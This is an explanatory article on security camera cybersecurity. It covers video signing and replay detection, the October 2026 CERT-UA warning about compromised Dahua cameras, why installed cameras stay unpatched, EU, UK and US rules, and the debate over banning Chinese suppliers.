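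Suppose a camera records 10 frames a second and signs their hashes as a group once a second. If someone paints an intruder out of the fourth frame, that frame's hash no longer matches the signed one. If someone deletes the frame, the recorder has nine frames but ten signed hashes. If someone deletes all of group 500, group 501 arrives straight after group 499 and refers to a signature that is missing.

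Replayed footage is harder to detect because its signatures are genuine. A recorder that checks only whether each signature is valid will accept last night's footage of an empty corridor. To detect the replay, the recorder also has to compare the signed time with its own clock, and the group's number with the last one it received. In a stricter design, the recorder sends the camera a new random number every few seconds and checks for it in the next signature, so footage from last night fails the check.

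Axis builds video signing into its cameras, and ONVIF, the industry body that sets communication standards for security cameras, has published a specification for it. Signing is most useful for showing after an incident that nobody has altered the exported footage. To catch a replay during an intrusion, software must check the signatures live and raise an alarm when one fails. If the video is compressed again on its way to the recorder, the frames change and the original signatures no longer match.

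A valid signature shows only that a particular camera signed particular images. An attacker who controls the camera's software can pass false images to the signing chip, which will sign them. The chip may prevent the attacker from copying the key, but they don't need a copy while they control the camera. Signing also doesn't protect against a staged scene. If an intruder hangs a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens, or wears an adversarial patch, the camera signs an accurate image of the photograph or patch.

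### Ukraine's warning of October 2026

In October 2026, Ukraine's government cyber response team, CERT-UA, warned that hackers were getting into Dahua cameras and recorders, changing settings and creating accounts. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the agency did not say who the hackers were, when they got in, or how many devices they reached. The warning is therefore poor evidence of the problem's size, but it explains well how the usual safeguards can fail.

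A firewall normally blocks connections from outside but lets devices inside open connections outwards, as when an employee visits a website. Dahua's remote viewing service, Easy4IP, relies on these outbound connections. Компьютерное Обозрение's *CERT-UA попереджає про злам камер Dahua через хмарний доступ* (2026) explains that the camera connects to Dahua's cloud and registers under its serial number. Anyone who can use the cloud service to reach that serial number can reach the camera through the connection it has already opened. A site can therefore be exposed even if its firewall is correctly configured and none of its cameras is directly visible from the internet.

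The serial numbers follow a predictable pattern, so attackers can guess many of them and check which ones are registered. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* quotes a CERT-UA statement warning owners not to consider a device secure just because they think nobody knows its serial number.

Once they had found a device, the attackers could guess a weak password or use one of two authentication bypasses that Dahua had fixed by October 2021. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told owners that month to update immediately (*Vulnerabilities in Dahua's Cameras*, 2021), so they had had five years to do it. Owners could have blocked both methods by setting a strong password and installing the update, but neither step alone would have been enough. Turning off cloud access would have closed this route to both methods, unless the camera was also directly exposed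 to the internet.

CERT-UA recommends turning it off wherever nobody needs it. For remote viewing, CERT-UA advises owners to use an encrypted connection into their own network and accept only approved addresses. It also tells them to install updates manually and look for unfamiliar accounts, changed settings and text added over the picture. Checking accounts matters even after an update, because an update that fixes a bypass may not remove hidden accounts like those the CameraSwarm operator added.

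Attackers were also still trying a 2021 flaw in Hikvision equipment. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Хтось масово зламує вебкамери в Україні* (2026) reports that the security company GreyNoise saw a wave of attempts in Ukraine from 23 September to 1 October. The attackers sent only a test command and installed nothing. According to Cybernews' *Hackers revive old Hikvision camera trick in spy campaign*, GreyNoise could not tell whether they had compromised any cameras. Trying a five-year-old flaw is reasonable if many cameras remain unpatched.

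### Why installed cameras stay unpatched

Internet scans give a rough idea of how many cameras remain exposed to known flaws. In May 2022, seven months after the Dahua fixes, Estonia's cybersecurity authority found almost 1,500 Dahua devices that were easily visible online. About 200 of them (13%) were still potentially vulnerable to at least one known flaw, according to Postimees' *Eestis on paarsada väljapressimistele avatud Hiina tootja valvekaamerat lappimata turvaaukudega*. In July 2026, Censys found more than a million cameras of various makes reachable from the internet in Europe, and at least 87,000 of them, about one in twelve, had known flaws, according to iPress' *У Європі виявили 87 000 вразливих IP-камер, якими може скористатись розвідка рф* (2026).

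The scans cover different equipment, so the lower share in 2026 doesn't prove that owners have improved. Both scans probably undercount the problem, because an internet scan generally won't find a camera that is reachable only through its maker's cloud.

Little prompts an owner to update a camera, since one with a five-year-old flaw records as well as one without. The installer may have left years ago, the guards only watch the pictures, and the IT department may not know the camera exists. Wayne Dorris, a cybersecurity manager at Axis, wanted the company to publish its flaws in public databases partly to reach customers who had lost touch with their installers, according to Security Management's *Latest Disclosure of Camera System Vulnerability Shows Evolution in Security Manufacturer’s Relationship*. Axis had fixes ready weeks before it announced its 2025 flaws, but Dorris guessed that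 fewer customers had installed them than should have.

Updating also takes work. At ten minutes per camera, a site with 300 cameras would need 50 hours. Each camera stops recording while it restarts, and staff may first have to check that the new firmware works with the site's video management software. Management tools can update many cameras at once, but a 98% success rate would still leave six of the 300 without the update for an attacker to find. Putting the cameras on a network with no internet connection makes them harder to reach, but someone then has to bring the updates in by hand.

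Some owners don't know who made their equipment. In *Compromised DVRs and Finding Them in the Wild*, Jaffe (2026) traced an automated attack on a decoy computer to a hijacked video recorder in Spain. The recorder carried the Airspace brand, but Dahua had made it, so an owner could read a warning about Dahua and not realise it applied to them. The recorder's firmware dated from August 2014 or earlier, and other people had been reporting attacks from its address since November 2025.

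Some equipment has no update to install. In a December 2024 notice, IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, told owners of certain recorders to replace them immediately with models that still receive support.

Newer cameras may be safer, but sites benefit only when they replace the old ones. For a 2024 investigation, journalists and Ukrainian security specialists tested three cameras made in 2015, 2019 and 2023. A specialist broke into the oldest, a Hikvision model, in about 15 minutes, according to RFE/RL's *China's Hikvision, Dahua Security Cameras Heighten Risks Of Russian Attacks On Ukraine*. The newest, also from Hikvision, required a strong password. Three cameras are too few to establish a trend. Even if newer cameras are safer, a site that replaces a tenth of its cameras each year will still be using half of its old ones after five years.

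A government can step in when owners don't act. Ukraine's security service has found and secured about 40,000 cameras since 2022, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Antoniuk cites. That number is small compared with the number of devices in the country. Four companies alone imported almost two million Hikvision and Dahua cameras and related devices between 2014 and 2022.

### What the law requires

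Most of the new rules apply to companies that sell equipment. These rules make future cameras safer but don't require private owners to update the cameras they have already installed.

| Rule | Who must comply | When it applies | Does it cover adversarial inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors of connected products | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Only indirectly, for products that are also high-risk AI systems |
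| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes, by name |
| UK connected-product rules | Makers, importers and distributors of consumer products | Since 29 April 2024 | No |
| US limits on Chinese equipment | Federal agencies and contractors; companies seeking approval to sell equipment | In stages since 2018 | No |
| FTC settlement with Verkada | Verkada | Since 2024 | No |

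The Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these and covers security cameras, alarm systems and door readers. Makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. They already have to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. This reporting duty covers older products, but the design rules generally don't apply to a camera put on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it. A site that buys a camera in November 2027 could therefore use it for ten years without the design rules applying to it.

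Article 15 of the AI Act is the only rule in the table that explicitly requires protection against adversarial examples, along with poisoned training data. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, gives two new dates, the earlier for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and the later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

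Few of the fence cameras and gates described so far are likely to count as high-risk. A camera that compares passers-by with a watch list probably does, but the Act's definition of remote identification leaves out systems that only confirm someone's identity to let them into a building, which should exclude most employee gates. A person detector at a warehouse fence isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, though one at a power station might qualify as a safety component of the electricity supply. Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate" and sets no minimum success rate for detectors.

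The British rules, made under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, are narrower. Makers can't ship products with a shared or easily guessed password. They must provide a way to report flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. A camera sold only to businesses generally falls outside the rules.

The FTC took action against Verkada in August 2024, more than three years after the breach. It alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to require strong, unique passwords or adequately encrypt customers' data, despite advertising good security. The settlement requires Verkada to run a security programme that outside assessors check. Verkada also paid a $2.95 million penalty for breaking the rules on marketing emails, not for the breach. The case concerned only ordinary security, but it shows that American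 regulators can act against a vendor whose security doesn't match its promises.

Owners do face some indirect pressure. According to Postimees, they could be fined under EU data protection law if a compromised camera leaks personal data.

### Whether to ban suppliers

Some governments have gone further and restricted equipment from certain makers. The Czech cyber agency NÚKIB (2025) considers cameras from Hikvision and Dahua highly risky on technical, political, legal and ethical grounds, and reports that Chinese makers have more than half the world market for networked cameras.

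The best argument for a ban is that a maker can get into its devices without breaking in, because it writes the firmware updates and often runs the cloud service. The 2019 Dahua camera in the Ukrainian test sent the user's login and password to servers that Dahua controls, according to Fakty ICTV's *В Украине тысячи китайских камер видеонаблюдения могут передавать данные производителю* (2024). The data was encrypted, but the specialists thought the maker could easily decrypt it. A stronger password doesn't help if the maker receives it too. However, the test did not show that Dahua or the Chinese government had misused the data.

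The US has applied this argument in stages. Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain Dahua equipment in 2018. In 2022, the telecommunications regulator, the FCC, stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua equipment that it considered a security risk. A company that wasn't on the FCC's list could still put a listed company's chip in its own camera until 13 October 2026, when a new rule closed that gap. Nine days later, the FCC announced it had blocked a car camera and a wireless video transmitter because both contained a Huawei subsidiary's surveillance chip with built-in face detection, as Infobae's *Estados Unidos bloqueó por primera vez dos aparatos por llevar un chip* (2026) reports.

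The list now also includes foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" from any manufacturer, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). This could affect patrol robots, though makers can seek an exemption if they commit to moving production to the US.

The component rule isn't retroactive either. Products that the FCC approved before 13 October keep their approval, so a site can go on using them. In Ukraine, cheap and familiar equipment has also been hard to give up. Antoniuk reports that, according to procurement records, Ukrainian government institutions and military units were still buying Dahua products in 2026.

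Critics of bans reply that well-regarded makers, such as Axis of Sweden and Verkada of the US, also ship serious flaws. According to TechRadar's *Hackers could take over millions of Dahua CCTV cameras*, researchers at the security company Bitdefender found two more critical flaws in over 100 Dahua models, both of which Dahua has since fixed. But a long list of flaws doesn't prove a maker's products are worse than its rivals', because attackers and researchers pay more attention to widely used equipment.

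The two sides are mostly arguing about different attackers. A ban makes sense for a ministry or a power station that has to worry about a foreign state using its influence over a supplier, but it does much less for a warehouse whose most likely attacker guesses passwords. The hackers in the October warning appear to have relied on old flaws and weak passwords, neither of which requires the maker's help. A site that replaced all its Dahua cameras with another brand, but chose equally weak passwords and never updated the new cameras, would remain easy to attack.

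### Official guidance

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, reproduces the catalogue's entry for one of the two Dahua bypasses, which CISA added on 21 August 2024. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 11 September to fix the flaw or stop using the equipment. The fix had by then been available for almost three years, so a private owner who waits for a flaw to appear in the catalogue may wait far too long. CISA's voluntary performance goals for organisations also include changing default passwords, using multi-factor login and keeping vulnerable services off the internet.

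NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers door access systems alongside industrial equipment. It recommends dividing networks into zones, limiting remote access, and testing updates before installing them. In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority's Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems scheme assesses how well products such as cameras and access control systems resist cyberattacks, so buyers can choose one that has passed.

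NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning doesn't set a minimum standard for security cameras. A buyer can ask for a camera that meets a recognised standard for passwords and updates, but can't cite an equivalent official standard for resistance to adversarial clothing.
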